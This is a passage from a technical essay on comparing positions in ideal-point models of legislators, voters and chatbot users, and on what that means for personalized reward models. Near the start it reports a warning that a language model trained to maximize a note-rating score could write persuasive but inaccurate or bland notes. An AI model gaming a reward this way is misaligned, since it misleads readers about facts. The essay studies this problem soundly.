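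The paper is a proposal and research agenda, not an experiment. It cites 2024 work in which an automated system could, under certain circumstances, write notes similar in quality to human ones. That work suggests that language models can write useful notes, but it did not test training them on predicted intercepts.

Li and colleagues warn that such training could produce persuasive but inaccurate notes if raters cannot always tell the difference. They also expect that a model trained only to maximize the intercept would write bland, inoffensive notes, so they suggest also rewarding novelty.

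The identification problem makes both risks more serious. An intercept may combine a note's quality with its appeal to the average rater and, if people judge by distance, with how moderate it is. When the algorithm only chooses among existing human-written notes, these extra components can change which one it picks. A language model in training can learn to write notes that increase whichever component is easiest to raise. X's limit on a note's factor would restrict how far the notes could lean to one side, but would not discourage blandness.

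Human ratings of the finished notes would reveal some failures, such as a reward model that mispredicts what people like, but not a misplaced neutral point, because the same algorithm would turn those ratings into intercepts. To find out whether training had improved the notes, researchers would need to check the notes' accuracy separately, as well as whether their intercepts had risen.

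## Comparing the positions of people who judged different items

Community Notes can place its raters on one scale because raters with different viewpoints judge the same notes. If two groups judge no items in common, a model can fit every choice in both groups and still provide no information about where one group stands relative to the other.

Suppose two legislatures vote on entirely separate bills, and separate fits place three members of each at 0, 1 and 2. On one of the second legislature's bills, a member at position u has log-odds of 2u − 1 of voting yes. We can multiply that legislature's positions by 3 and add 10 without changing the probability of any vote, as long as we adjust its bills to match. This bill's log-odds become (2/3)(u − 10) − 1, where u is now the member's new position.

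| Member of the second legislature | First map | Second map | Log-odds of yes on both maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 10 | −1 |
| Second | 1 | 13 | 1 |
| Third | 2 | 16 | 3 |

The votes fit both maps equally well. The two legislatures look identical on the first map. On the second, everyone in the second legislature is far to the right of everyone in the first, and its members are three times as far apart.

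Researchers sometimes rescale each group's positions to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Comparing the rescaled scores across groups assumes that both groups have the same average and spread. Clinton and colleagues used this method for the US Senate of 2001–02, to compare senators before and after control of the chamber changed hands. Lofland, Rodríguez and Moser (2016), in *Assessing differences in legislators' revealed preferences*, object that this rescaling doesn't ensure that the two sets of votes share a scale.

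### Shared bills and shared members

If both legislatures vote on the same bill, its log-odds must agree on both scales. In the example, the bill has log-odds of 2u − 1 in the first legislature and (2/3)(u − 10) − 1 in the second, so we subtract 10 from the second legislature's positions and divide by 3 to match the first scale. One bridging item is therefore enough in one dimension, provided that members of both legislatures vote equally consistently. In d dimensions, we need d bridging items, which must divide the members in different directions.

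People who belong to both groups can also link them. A member who has served in both chambers has a position on each scale, and d + 1 such members determine the conversion, just as d + 1 anchors determine a single map. Lofland and colleagues cite work by Shor and McCarty that compares state legislatures with Congress this way. The method assumes that members don't change their positions when they change chambers.

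One member who does move can distort the whole scale. Suppose two members are at 0 and 1 in the House, and their Senate scores are 2 and 5. We would convert Senate scores to the House scale by subtracting 2 and dividing by 3. But if the second member had moved to 1.5 on entering the Senate, the score would be 6.5, and we would divide by 4.5. A senator with a score of 11 would then be placed at 2 instead of 3.

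To compare voters with legislators, researchers put the questions behind roll-call votes to survey respondents and fit one model to their answers and the legislators' votes, a method called joint scaling. It responds to an objection Christopher Achen raised in 1978, that a correlation between legislators' and constituents' views doesn't show that the two are close (Lewis and Tausanovitch, 2013, *Has Joint Scaling Solved the Achen Objection to Miller and Stokes?*). If the voters of three districts are at −1, 0 and 1 and their legislators are at 2, 3 and 4, the correlation is perfect, yet every legislator is three units to the right of the district's voters.

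### Do shared questions provide a shared scale?

Lewis and Tausanovitch conclude that joint scaling is not enough to solve Achen's problem. Jessee's *(How) Can We Estimate the Ideology of Citizens and Political Elites* (2016) also reports problems with the standard way of jointly scaling citizens and politicians. Jessee warns that researchers have paid little attention to how much the results depend on modelling assumptions and the choice of data.

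Joint scaling can go wrong when one group answers less consistently than the other. Suppose a question has its cutting point at 0 for everyone, but a slope of 3 among 100 legislators and only 0.5 among 20,000 voters, whose answers are less consistent. Voters supply 99.5% of the answers, so a joint model will estimate a slope close to 0.5. A legislator at 1 has log-odds of 3, which the joint model can reproduce only by moving the legislator to about 6. If most questions are like this one, the legislators will look far more extreme than the voters even if the two groups hold the same range of views.

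Researchers can test the link if they have more shared questions than they need to make it. They fit the model to each group separately, then check whether a single shift and stretch converts one group's cutting points into the other's. Suppose three questions have cutting points at 0, 1 and 2 among voters. Cutting points of 5, 7 and 9 among legislators would pass, but 5, 9 and 7 would fail because the second and third questions have changed places. The test cannot detect a difference that affects all questions equally. If voters read every question as one unit further left than legislators do, the shift will include that unit, so the questions will still pass but the comparison between the groups will be off by one unit.

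Studies that report a gap between groups assume that the groups understand the shared questions in the same way. For example, *Using Joint Scaling Methods to Study Ideology and Representation* reports that legislators in Brazil, Mexico and Peru tend to be to the left of their voters. That conclusion depends on this assumption, but the order of the legislators among themselves does not.

### Estimating who stayed in place

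In May 2001, Senator James Jeffords left the Republican Party and gave the Democrats control of the Senate. When Clinton and colleagues fitted the votes from before and after his switch separately, several senators seemed to have moved, including both party leaders. Lofland and colleagues instead fitted both periods together and estimated which senators were bridges, meaning that their positions stayed the same. Their model gives each senator either one position for both periods or two unrelated positions, and calculates the probability of each. In one dimension, it requires at least two bridges.

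One study of senators' votes found evidence that changing party may affect how a senator votes, but no evidence that a change in majority status does. Testing 100 senators separately will probably make a few appear to have changed position by chance, and the study's model accounts for this.

Moser, Rodríguez and Lofland (2021), in *Multiple Ideal Points*, extend the approach to policy areas, so that a member of the House can have different positions on agriculture and defence on a common scale. Estimating which members are bridges is useful because the obvious candidates may be wrong. *Explaining Differences in Voting Patterns Across Voting Domains Using Hierarchical Bayesian Models* (2023), which compares procedural votes with votes on final passage, points out that party leaders are natural bridges but are also among the members whose behaviour is most interesting to study.

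These models still need an assumption about how senators move overall. Suppose separate fits place five senators at −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 in the first period and at −2, −1, 1, 2 and 3 in the second. Either the three on the right moved one unit to the right, or the two on the left moved one unit to the left and the second scale's zero is one unit further left. A model of this kind will tend to fit the second explanation, because it requires fewer senators to have moved. If all five had moved one unit to the right, the model would estimate no movement. The result on majority status is therefore better evidence against changes in particular senators than against a shift that affected nearly everyone.

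### Users who write their own prompts

Chatbot users often rate answers to their own prompts, so two users may have no items in common. The shared map f is then the only link between them, and their positions are comparable only if f works the same way across different kinds of prompt.

Suppose one group of users asks only for code and another only for stories. If f adds 5 to the position of every story, and training adds 5 to the ideal point of every user who asks for stories, the distances between these users and their responses stay the same. In PAL-A, two prototypes far enough apart could represent both groups' ideal points with or without this shift. A linear f can also shift all the stories if one number in the embedding indicates whether the text is a story. Both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt, so that number is the same for both, and these users' choices don't determine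 its weight.

Users who ask for both code and stories can serve as bridges, like legislators who have served in two chambers. PAL-A gives each user one ideal point for all prompts, so it treats every such user as a bridge. A reward model could instead use the approach of Moser and colleagues to estimate which users have the same ideal point for both code and stories.

Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, prove what is enough to link people in a simpler model. Their annotators, whom they call experts, all share one reward function R and differ only in a trust value α_i:

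log-odds that expert i prefers a to b = α_i × (R(a) − R(b))

An expert with a positive α_i tends to choose the option with the higher reward, one with α_i near zero chooses almost at random, and one with a negative α_i tends to choose the worse option. The theorem requires a chain of comparisons that connects all the options, and a chain of experts in which each expert and the next have both judged at least one pair of options with unequal rewards. The choice probabilities then determine the rewards up to an added constant and a nonzero scale factor, with the trust values α_i divided by the same factor.

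Experts' trust values may not be comparable if the experts judge no pairs in common. If two experts judge separate sets of options, we can double the reward gaps in the second expert's set and halve that expert's trust value without changing any choice probability. Hosseini and colleagues give their experts separate pairs in their experiments and acknowledge that the theorem doesn't cover this case. When the experts share a reward network, training on one expert's choices also changes the predicted rewards for options that only the other has seen. They call this "an optimization mechanism, not an identifiability result".

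How well a reward model can compare people who judged different items depends on how restricted its network is. In one simulation, the model was given the formula for the true reward and had to estimate only its 16 unknown numbers. With three reliable experts and one who preferred the worse options, it recovered the correct direction of the reward in all 200 runs, although no two experts had judged the same pair. Every expert's choices carried information about the same 16 numbers. A flexible network can instead fit different kinds of prompt almost independently, which leaves much less basis for comparing the people who asked them.

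When three of the four experts preferred the worse options, the same method learned the reversed reward every time. Multiplying all rewards and trust values by −1 leaves every probability unchanged, so the majority determines the direction. Following the majority makes sense if the minority is mistaken or malicious. But if nine users want short answers and one wants long ones, the model will reverse the tenth user's choices and treat them as evidence that short answers are better.

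### Strong tastes and careful answers

The calculation for legislators and voters also applies to individuals. Suppose a user with an ideal point of 1 chooses between responses at −0.5 and 0.5, and then between responses at 1.5 and 2.5. A second user has the same ideal point but answers more carefully, which doubles the log-odds of every choice. A third user has an ideal point of 2 and answers as carefully as the first.

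| | Picks 0.5 over −0.5 | Picks 2.5 over 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| User at 1, ordinary care | 88% | 12% |
| User at 1, more careful | 98% | 2% |
| User at 2, ordinary care | 98% | 50% |

If we had only the first pair and assumed that everyone was equally careful, we would place the second user at 2, which the second pair shows is wrong. To separate position from consistency, a developer therefore needs comparisons with midpoints on both sides of the user and a model that estimates each user's consistency. The same applies to groups. If they share two bills with different cutting points, the distance between those points determines the stretch, and researchers can then use the slopes to estimate which group votes more consistently.

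Under an inner-product reward, comparisons can't separate how strong a user's tastes are from how consistently the user chooses, because the norm of the user's vector reflects both. When the weights must sum to one, as in PAL-B and LoRe, the norm can't vary freely, so the model may instead represent a careless user as an even mixture of opposing tastes. Senator Proxmire's position in the centre of the NOMINATE scale had a similar cause.

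### How uncertain the positions are

In the earlier PAL example, a new user chose the medium response over the terse one in seven of ten comparisons, which put the user at 0.92 on a line with prototypes at 0 and 2. The standard error is about 0.35, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.25 to 1.6 and covers two-thirds of the line. With a hundred comparisons and the same proportion of choices, the interval would run from 0.71 to 1.14.

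Even these intervals are too narrow, because they treat the responses' positions and the prototypes as known. NOMINATE's standard errors have the same flaw, since the program calculates each member's error while holding the bills fixed. Lewis and Poole (2003), in *Measuring Bias and Uncertainty in Ideal Point Estimates via the Parametric Bootstrap*, measured how much this matters:

1. Fit the model and calculate the probability of each vote that members cast.
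2. Keep each vote with that probability and otherwise reverse it, which gives a new table of simulated votes.
3. Fit the whole model again to the simulated votes, and rotate the new map to match the original.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times and measure how much each member's position varies.

For the Senate of 1967–68, NOMINATE's own standard errors on the first dimension were about half as large as those from the simulations. Most of the simulated errors were still small, because most senators had voted hundreds of times. Charles Goodell, who joined in September 1968, had only 31 usable votes. In a version of the model with squared distances, his standard error on the second dimension was 0.30, while 92 of the 101 senators had errors of 0.10 or less. Many chatbot users make fewer than 31 comparisons.

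The size of a standard error also depends on how researchers fix the scale. Lewis and Poole compared NOMINATE, the squared-distance model and the Bayesian model for the Senate of 1997–98. The positions correlated at 0.988 or more, but the Bayesian model's standard errors correlated negatively with those of the other two. NOMINATE gives extreme senators small errors because their positions can't move past the edge of its scale, whereas the Bayesian model gives them the largest errors. Part of the Bayesian uncertainty came from the whole scale shifting from draw to draw. When Lewis and Poole gave every draw a mean of zero, the average error fell from 0.073 to 0.043.

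They don't recommend a single scale, but their results support asking questions whose answers don't depend on the choice of scale. All three methods gave similar margins of error for senators' ranks, and under each one Susan Collins was the most likely median senator, with a probability between 60% and 73%.

Refitting a model 1,000 times takes a lot of computation. Seo and colleagues avoid this by treating the bills' slopes and constants as random and averaging over them, so each member's standard error includes uncertainty about the bills. In their tests on congressional votes, the results closely matched the simulations. A related method also estimated positions well, but its standard errors were considerably off. All of these methods assume that the voting model is correct, and none accounts for uncertainty about whether two groups share a scale.

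Applying Lewis and Poole's procedure to a reward model would mean repeatedly simulating users' choices and retraining f, the prototypes and the user weights on each simulated dataset. That may be feasible for a small network on a frozen embedding. Refitting only a new user's weights would repeat NOMINATE's mistake of treating the other estimated parameters as known.

### Choosing a jury

Predicting one user's choices doesn't require comparable positions, but selecting people to represent the others may.

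*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* uses learned annotator weights to form a jury. Each juror's reward function ranks a set of candidate responses, and a voting rule picks the winner. Multiplying a juror's weights by a positive number doesn't change the juror's ranking, so it doesn't affect the vote. Suppose two careless users want shorter answers, each with a weight of −1 on length, and one careful user wants longer answers, with a weight of 3. Averaging their rewards would favour longer answers, but a short answer would beat a long one by two votes to one. However, voting also ignores real differences in how much people care.

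The paper tests this with simulated annotators from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries and six hand-specified reward functions for moral concerns such as care and authority. Weights fitted to 20 comparisons from each annotator correctly ordered 86% to 91% of response pairs, though real annotators would probably be harder to fit.

The test selects jurors at random, with equal numbers from each century on the mixed jury, and leaves better selection methods to future work. Choosing jurors whose weights are far apart would require comparable positions, which random selection does not. Suppose two annotators have weights of (1, 1) and (1, −1) on two learned reward functions, which are 90 degrees apart. If we multiply the second function by 10 and divide its weights by 10, the weights become (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), only 11 degrees apart, although both annotators still rank every response as before.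 A selection method based on angles might include both annotators before the rescaling but treat them as duplicates after it.

The same problem affects the paper's guarantee about how closely a jury tracks a changing population. The guarantee is that the distance between the jury's directions and the population's is at most the sum of three errors, which come from estimating the weights, having a finite jury, and keeping older jurors. The last error is (ω − 1)δ/2, where ω is the number of periods whose jurors remain in the pool and δ is the most that the population can move in one period. With five periods and a δ of 0.02, it is 0.04. Rescaling a reward function changes all these distances, so a small number means little unless something other than the choices fixes the scale.

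A safer method is to compare how annotators rank the same responses. On a question about gender equality, the paper reports an average rank correlation of 0.74 among the simulated 16th-century jurors and 0.08 among the 20th-century ones. Rescaling a reward function and its weights doesn't change these figures. But if annotators have judged only answers to their own prompts, their rankings of a common set are predictions that depend on f.

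Developers can reduce this dependence by asking everyone to judge some of the same responses. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* has new annotators answer a selection of the original questions. These questions work as bridging items between periods as long as they still mean the same thing to the new annotators.

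## When people at opposite ends give the same answer

Bridging items link people only if an answer means the same thing whoever gives it. *Ends Against the Middle* (Duck-Mayr and Montgomery, 2023) examines votes and survey answers that don't meet this condition, because people at opposite ends of a scale reject the same proposal for opposite reasons.

Duck-Mayr and Montgomery begin the working paper behind the article with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a member of the Democratic Socialists of America who championed the Green New Deal. Yet after more than 540 votes in the Congress of 2019–20, a version of NOMINATE placed her to the right of about 86% of House Democrats. It also put her allies in "the Squad", Ilhan Omar, Ayanna Pressley and Rashida Tlaib, on the conservative side of the party.

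The cause was votes like the one in February 2019 on a bill to avert a government shutdown, which passed 300 to 128. Conservative Republicans voted no because the bill had no money for a border wall. The Squad also voted no, and liberal opponents complained that the bill did too little to cut funding for detention at the border. Standard scaling treats each shared no vote as a sign that two members are close, so these votes pulled the Squad towards the Republicans.

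### Choosing between two outcomes and judging one

If members choose the nearer of two outcomes, the cutting point splits the line in two, and the chance of a yes vote keeps rising in one direction along it. Such responses are called monotone. If members instead vote yes when a bill is close enough to what they want, the yes votes come from a region around the bill, and members beyond either edge vote no. These responses are called single-peaked.

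Lei and Rodriguez (2023), in *A Novel Class of Unfolding Models for Binary Preference Data*, express the second case as a choice among three positions. One stands for yes, and two stand for no, one on each side of it. With squared distances and the noise that gives a logistic curve, the formula is:

chance of yes = exp(−(u_i − y)²) / [exp(−(u_i − y)²) + exp(−(u_i − n₁)²) + exp(−(u_i − n₂)²)]

Here y is the position of a yes vote, and n₁ and n₂ are the two positions of a no vote. Suppose a bill is at 0, the existing law is at 2, and some members prefer a more left-wing policy at −2.

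| Member's position | Chance of yes, compared only with existing law | Chance of yes, compared with both alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | over 99.9% | 2% |
| −1 | over 99.9% | 50% |
| 0 | 98% | 96% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 2% | 2% |

The first curve is S-shaped, falling from near 100% on the left, through 50% at 1, towards zero on the right. The second is a hump that peaks at 0, and members at −2 are as likely to vote no as members at 2.

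NOMINATE's bell-shaped utility doesn't solve the problem. For a member far to the left, the chance of a yes vote drops back towards 50% but never below it, because the bill is still closer to them than the existing law is.

The second curve may seem irrational, since a no vote from a member at −2 helps keep the law at 2. Duck-Mayr and Montgomery mention two explanations from other researchers. Members may be holding out for a better bill, or they may want to show voters how far they are from their party's leaders. The models describe the votes equally well whichever explanation is right.

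### Models with a peak

Duck-Mayr and Montgomery use the generalized graded unfolding model, which Roberts, Donoghue and Laughlin proposed in 2000 for survey statements. It splits each observed answer into two hidden ones, depending on which side of the item the person is on. If x is how far the person is to the right of the item, the four hidden answers to a yes-or-no question have these weights:

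| Hidden answer | Weight |
|---|---|
| No, from the left | 1 |
| Yes, from the left | exp(a(x + c)) |
| Yes, from the right | exp(a(2x + c)) |
| No, from the right | exp(3ax) |

The chance of a yes is the sum of the two middle weights divided by the sum of all four. The parameter a determines how sharply answers change with position, and c determines how wide the yes region is. With both at 1, a person exactly at the item has weights of 1, 2.7, 2.7 and 1, so the chance of a yes is 73%. For a person two units to the right of the item, the weights are 1, 20, 148 and 403, and the chance is 29%. The chance is also 29% two units to the left, but there nearly all the weight for no is on the first hidden answer.

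This takes only one more number per item than the standard model, but the curve has to be symmetric. Lei and Rodriguez let it fall at different rates on the two sides, and their model also includes the standard one as a limiting case. If the left-wing alternative in the example moves from −2 to −20, almost nobody finds it attractive, and the curve changes from a hump to an S over the range where members are.

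In the example, members at −2 and 2 each have a 98% probability of voting no, so a single-peaked model has to use other votes to infer which side a no came from. Party-line votes are usually enough. On one procedural vote in the House of 2019–20, all 230 Democrats present voted yes and all 197 Republicans present voted no. A member who sides with the Democrats on votes like that, but joins the Republicans against moderate bills, fits best at the far left.

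A fitting program can still get stuck with members on the wrong side. To avoid this, Duck-Mayr and Montgomery run several linked searches at once. Some accept worse arrangements more readily, which helps them move between distant solutions, and the searches periodically swap arrangements. The whole map can also flip, as in the standard model. In the 1971–72 Senate, the estimate for the conservative Barry Goldwater jumped from one end to the other until the researchers required Edward Kennedy to be on the left.

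The added flexibility does little harm when responses are monotone. Duck-Mayr and Montgomery simulated 100 people answering 400 questions according to the standard model. The two models' estimated positions correlated at 0.999, because the unfolding model placed the peaks outside the range of people's positions.

### Small gains in accuracy, large changes of position

In the working paper, the unfolding model placed the Squad as by far the most liberal members of the House and left most other members roughly where they had been. Duck-Mayr and Montgomery compared its predictions with NOMINATE's on 472 votes from the first half of 2019.

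| Votes predicted correctly | Unfolding model | NOMINATE, one dimension | NOMINATE, two dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All members | 95.3% | 95.2% | 95.2% |
| The Squad | 98.1% | 96.5% | 97.0% |
| The Squad, final passage only | 95.5% | 88.8% | 88.8% |

The gain for the House as a whole is about 240 votes out of some 200,000. Overall accuracy alone therefore gives almost no reason to prefer either model, though one places Ocasio-Cortez at the left edge of her party and the other places her near its right. The difference is much clearer for the Squad's votes on final passage, where one-dimensional NOMINATE was no better than chance at telling their yes votes from their no votes. The researchers tested both models on the same votes they used to fit them, so these figures probably overstate how well either model would predict new votes.

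Lei and Rodriguez reached similar conclusions with different models. They fitted each model to every House from 1987 to 2022 and compared the results using a score that rewards fit and penalizes flexibility. Their 2023 model beat the standard Bayesian model in all 18 Houses and the graded unfolding model in all but four. In the House of 2019–20, both unfolding models placed the Squad among the most liberal Democrats, while the standard model placed them among the centrists.

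A vote on that House's rules is a small example of the pattern. Most Democrats and three Republicans voted for the rules, and most Republicans and three Democrats voted against them. The three Republicans were moderates, but the Democrats who voted no included Ocasio-Cortez and Ro Khanna, who are among the most liberal members. The fitted curve for a yes vote peaks between the most liberal Democrats and the most conservative Republicans.

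Some of these votes may be explainable without a peak. A member might occasionally vote against the party for reasons unrelated to ideology, and a model that treats such votes as nearly impossible will attribute them to ideology. Lei and Rodriguez's 2024 model therefore replaces normally distributed noise with noise that makes large surprises more likely. This improved the fit in all four Houses they examined. For 2019–20, the members' ranks still correlated at 0.990 with those from the earlier model, so the main positions don't depend on how the model treats rare surprises. The ranks also correlated at 0.960 with those from the standard model, although a few members ranked very differently.

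A second dimension could also explain why people at opposite ends give the same answer. Duck-Mayr and Montgomery simulated votes with two dimensions and no single-peaked responses, and their model recovered the first dimension almost perfectly. A second dimension therefore doesn't always cause the model to find false peaks, but they concede that it could if it is related to extremity, as when party loyalty weakens towards the ends of the scale. Votes alone may not distinguish a very liberal member from a less liberal one who is disloyal to the party.

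The strongest evidence for the new positions comes from outside the votes. For example, Republicans objected that a 2019 spending bill gave too much to domestic programs and too little to the military, while Tlaib objected to a windfall for the "military industrial complex". Members' reputations are a less reliable check, because researchers may mainly notice rankings that look wrong.

The US Supreme Court provides a clearer example, because a justice can reject the majority's reasoning without accepting the other dissenters' reasoning. In *Comptroller of the Treasury of Maryland v. Wynne*, a 2015 tax case, Antonin Scalia and Clarence Thomas dissented from the right and Ruth Bader Ginsburg and Elena Kagan from the left. The standard model fitted a flat curve to this case, as if the votes had nothing to do with ideology. In about a quarter of the study's 203 divided cases, the most extreme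 justices from both sides voted together.

In surveys, the benefit depends on the questions. Duck-Mayr and Montgomery asked 2,621 people about immigration, and some of the statements could draw disagreement from both sides, such as one approving of the current level of enforcement. The new model's positions correlated with people's own descriptions of their ideology only slightly better than a standard model's did (0.627 against 0.618), perhaps because the other statements already provided enough information to place most people.

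### Ratings of a single response

An annotator who picks between two chatbot responses is choosing between two fixed options, so the monotone form is correct if distances are squared. A user who gives a single response a thumbs-up or thumbs-down has no second response to compare it with, and may reject it for being too short or too long. Duck-Mayr and Montgomery did not study chatbot ratings, so the following example is an inference from models of this kind, not an experimental result.

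Suppose three users want answers of 100, 300 and 500 words. Let the log-odds of a thumbs-up from each user be 2 minus the squared distance, where distance is the gap between the answer's length and the length that user wants, in hundreds of words.

| | 100-word answer | 300-word answer | 500-word answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| User who wants 100 words | 88% | 12% | about 0% |
| User who wants 300 words | 12% | 88% | 12% |
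| User who wants 500 words | about 0% | 12% | 88% |

If the chatbot writes only 300-word answers, the first and third users give identical ratings. A one-dimensional monotone model, of the kind used for roll-call votes, can fit these ratings perfectly by putting those two users at −1 and the second user at 1. Its scale measures how much people like the chatbot's usual answer, but a developer might read it as preferred length and conclude that the first and third users want the same thing.

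A few ratings of other answers may not correct this. Suppose each user rates ten medium answers, one brief answer and one detailed answer. If the model keeps the second user between the other two, it fits the medium answers badly, and the expected training penalty is at least 6.6 above the lowest possible value. If it puts the first and third users at the same point, the penalty is only 2.0 above that value, but the model then gives both of them a 44% chance of liking a brief answer, when the true figures are 88% and about 0%.

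Comparisons avoid this problem if people have to choose one of the responses. The first user picks the brief answer over the medium one 98% of the time, while the third almost always picks the medium one. But if annotators can also answer that both responses are bad, they can again give the same answer for opposite reasons.

A developer who has only ratings can use a distance reward with a threshold, as in the example, or give each user a number for generosity, as Community Notes does for its raters. The squared distance contains a term, −u_i², that depends only on the user. This term cancels in comparisons but not in ratings, so an inner product needs a constant for each user, as well as one for each response, to fit these ratings exactly. But a user's constant may not reflect generosity. If we measure positions from the medium answer, the user's term is −4 for the users who want 100 and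 500 words, and 0 for the one who wants 300. The first two look like harsh raters, but they are as generous as the third and want answers that the chatbot rarely gives.

### Moderate views or a mixture of extreme ones

Positions in the middle can be misleading too. Suppose one voter wants moderate policies on taxes and immigration, while another wants far-left policies on taxes and far-right ones on immigration. If a survey asks one yes-or-no question about each issue, both voters may give one liberal answer and one conservative answer. A one-dimensional model then puts both in the middle.

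Broockman argued in 2016 that many apparent moderates are like the second voter. *Moderates* (Broockman and Lauderdale, 2025) summarizes his finding that, on the typical issue, only 18% of voters supported a policy more moderate than either party's. Voters with a mix of liberal and conservative views were no more likely to do so than consistent liberals or conservatives.

Fowler, Hill and colleagues (2022), in *Moderates*, came to a different conclusion with a model that sorts survey respondents into three types:

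- "Downsians" have a position on a single liberal–conservative line and answer according to the standard roll-call formula.
- "Conversians" have real views that don't fit the line. For each question, they all share the same chance of a yes.
- "Inattentives" answer every question as if by tossing a coin.

The study covered almost 300,000 people. In Fowler's (2022) summary, nearly three-quarters of them had views that fit a single ideology, and most of those were moderate. The study estimated that about one in five had an idiosyncratic mix of liberal and conservative views, according to a passage quoted in Exploring the Problem Space's *Why Moderates Rule*.

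Broockman and Lauderdale object that the second type is far too narrow. An otherwise liberal opponent of abortion and an otherwise conservative supporter of abortion rights both have views that don't fit the line, but they can't both fit the second type, because everyone in it must have the same chance of answering yes to the question about abortion. The second type allows only one set of answer probabilities, while the first allows a different set for each position on the line, so most people end up closer to the line whatever their views are.

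To see how much this matters, they simulated 15,000 people answering five questions on each of 15 issues. For a third of them, views on one issue were unrelated to views on any other. For another third, ideology accounted for half the variation in views on each issue, and for the last third it determined their views completely. All three groups held moderate views on individual issues equally often.

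| True influence of ideology | Model classified as Downsian | Model classified as Downsian with a middle position |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 44% |
| Half of the variation | 88% | 24% |
| Complete | 94% | 18% |

The people with no overall ideology were therefore more than twice as likely to be classified as moderates as the people whose views followed ideology completely. The same may not have happened in the real surveys, since nobody knows how those respondents formed their views. But Broockman and Lauderdale also generated artificial surveys with the same correlations between questions as the real ones and only one type of respondent. The model still classified about the same share as Downsian, so its estimate of 73% is weak evidence that Downsians are a separate type.

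Broockman and Lauderdale also cite a finding that one dimension explains only about 30% of the variation in expressed opinions. This doesn't directly contradict the 73%, because one figure measures variation in answers and the other counts people. Someone can fit the line better than the two alternatives and still give many answers that the line doesn't predict. Broockman's 18% is more relevant, because it comes from asking people which policies they support instead of inferring this from their overall position. The 18% supports the view that many people in the middle hold a mixture of positions, though being more moderate than both parties is a demanding test of moderation.

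Better questions could help settle the dispute. Identifying a moderate on taxes takes two yes-or-no questions with different cutting points, because a single question only separates people on one side of its cutting point from those on the other. A moderate might support a small tax rise and oppose a large one, while someone at either end would support both or oppose both. Asking the same questions again some months later would help distinguish lasting views from careless answers, which look the same in a single survey.

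A reward model can confuse the same two kinds of people, even if it learns from comparisons. The user in the earlier example wants terse answers to factual questions but long bedtime stories. If the ideal points for these are 0 and 2, and half of the prompts are of each kind, the user prefers the medium response to the terse one 61% of the time, and to the long one just as often. If a model gives each user only one ideal point, as PAL-A does, and puts terse, medium and long responses at the same positions for both kinds of prompt, the best fit for this user is 1. A chatbot trained on that reward would tend to give medium answers to everything, which this user never likes best. Looking at the two kinds of prompt separately would reveal the mistake, because the user usually chooses terse over medium for factual questions and medium over terse for stories.

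## How many dimensions there are and what they mean

A map with one axis for the length of factual answers and another for the length of stories could represent the user who wants short factual answers and long stories. But researchers who add axes have to decide how many to use and what to call them. Political scientists have argued about both questions for decades.

### What an axis summarizes

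Roll-call scaling places members close together if they vote alike, whatever their reasons. Suppose two parties fight over whose allies should get a building contract, and every member votes with their party. That vote fits the main axis perfectly, with its cutting point between the parties, just as a vote on the size of the welfare state might. LegBranch's *Polarization is an output of our process* makes this point about patronage and cites the political scientist Frances Lee, who argues that scaling cannot distinguish partisan from ideological conflict.

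Two members can also get the same ideological score from different votes. *Horseshoes in Multidimensional Scaling and Local Kernel Methods* (Diaconis, Goel and Holmes, 2008) compares two House Republicans from 2005, Mary Bono and Gil Gutknecht. Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal group, rated members on 20 votes. Bono and Gutknecht each took the liberal side three times, so both were rated 15%, but they never did so on the same vote.

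In some legislatures, the main axis isn't left–right. Sosa, Luque and Valero (2025), in *Parapolitics and Roll-Call Voting in Colombia*, fitted a model to 136 votes by 147 Colombian senators from 2006 to 2010. The axis separated the governing coalition from everyone else. Senators on the coalition's side were also more likely to be implicated in a scandal over ties to illegal paramilitary groups. So an axis can correlate with important facts outside the votes without measuring ideology.

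### Party pressure and control of the agenda

An alternative to the ideological reading is that parties make their members vote together. Clinton and colleagues found signs of this in about a third of close Senate votes. Aldrich, Montgomery and Sparks (2014), in *Polarization and Ideology*, review evidence from places where parties are weaker. Jenkins found that the stable, low-dimensional pattern disappeared in the Confederate Congress, which had no strong parties. Other researchers found the same in US state legislatures without strong two-party systems. Votes on agricultural spending, where party pressure is probably weaker, also show several dimensions. These legislatures and votes differ in other ways, but all the comparisons suggest that party pressure helps produce the low-dimensional pattern.

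The other rival explanation is that leaders control which bills reach a vote. Suppose members have separate views on taxes and guns, but leaders allow votes only on bills for which the log-odds of a yes vote are 2 × (tax position) + (gun position) minus a constant. A member at (1, 0) and one at (0, 2) then have the same chance of voting yes on every bill. The chamber looks one-dimensional because no vote separates the two issues.

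The order of votes matters as well. Clinton and Meirowitz (2001), in *Agenda Constrained Legislator Ideal Points and the Spatial Voting Model*, point out that when a proposal passes, it becomes the alternative to the next one. Standard scaling ignores this and lets each bill's no outcome lie anywhere. In their example, three legislators vote on proposals A, B and C:

| | A against existing law | B against A | C against A |
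|---|---|---|---|
| Legislator 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Legislator 2 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Legislator 3 | No | No | Yes |

A standard model fits these votes perfectly on a line, with the legislators in the order 1, 2, 3, but no line fits once we account for the alternative to each proposal. The first two votes imply that A lies between legislators 1 and 3, so any move away from A along the line takes the outcome further from one of them. Since all three prefer C to A, a second dimension is needed. A standard program would discard the vote on C because it was unanimous, even though that vote shows the need for the second dimension. The argument depends on the assumption that legislators vote sincerely, without planning ahead for later votes.

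### The case for ideology

Defenders of the ideological reading can reply that they never claimed to measure private conviction. *Partition Decomposition for Roll Call Data* (Leibon, Pauls and colleagues, 2011) quotes Poole and Rosenthal's definition, under which voting is ideological "when positions are predictable across a wide set of issues". Someone who always votes the party line, whether out of belief or obedience, meets this definition.

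There is also evidence that the axis reflects more than party loyalty. Aldrich and colleagues, who are sceptical of the ideological reading, accept that members keep similar positions over time even relative to others in their own party, which party loyalty alone would not produce. Surveys that asked congressional candidates the same questions between 1996 and 2008 also show the parties moving apart, mainly over social issues, so changes in which bills reached a vote cannot fully explain the divergence in their votes. But candidates may also follow their party when they answer surveys.

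Part of this dispute is about what "ideology" means. Poole and Rosenthal's definition is adequate for predicting votes or describing coalitions, but not for inferring what members would do if their leaders stopped pressing them or if different bills came up.

### One dimension or many

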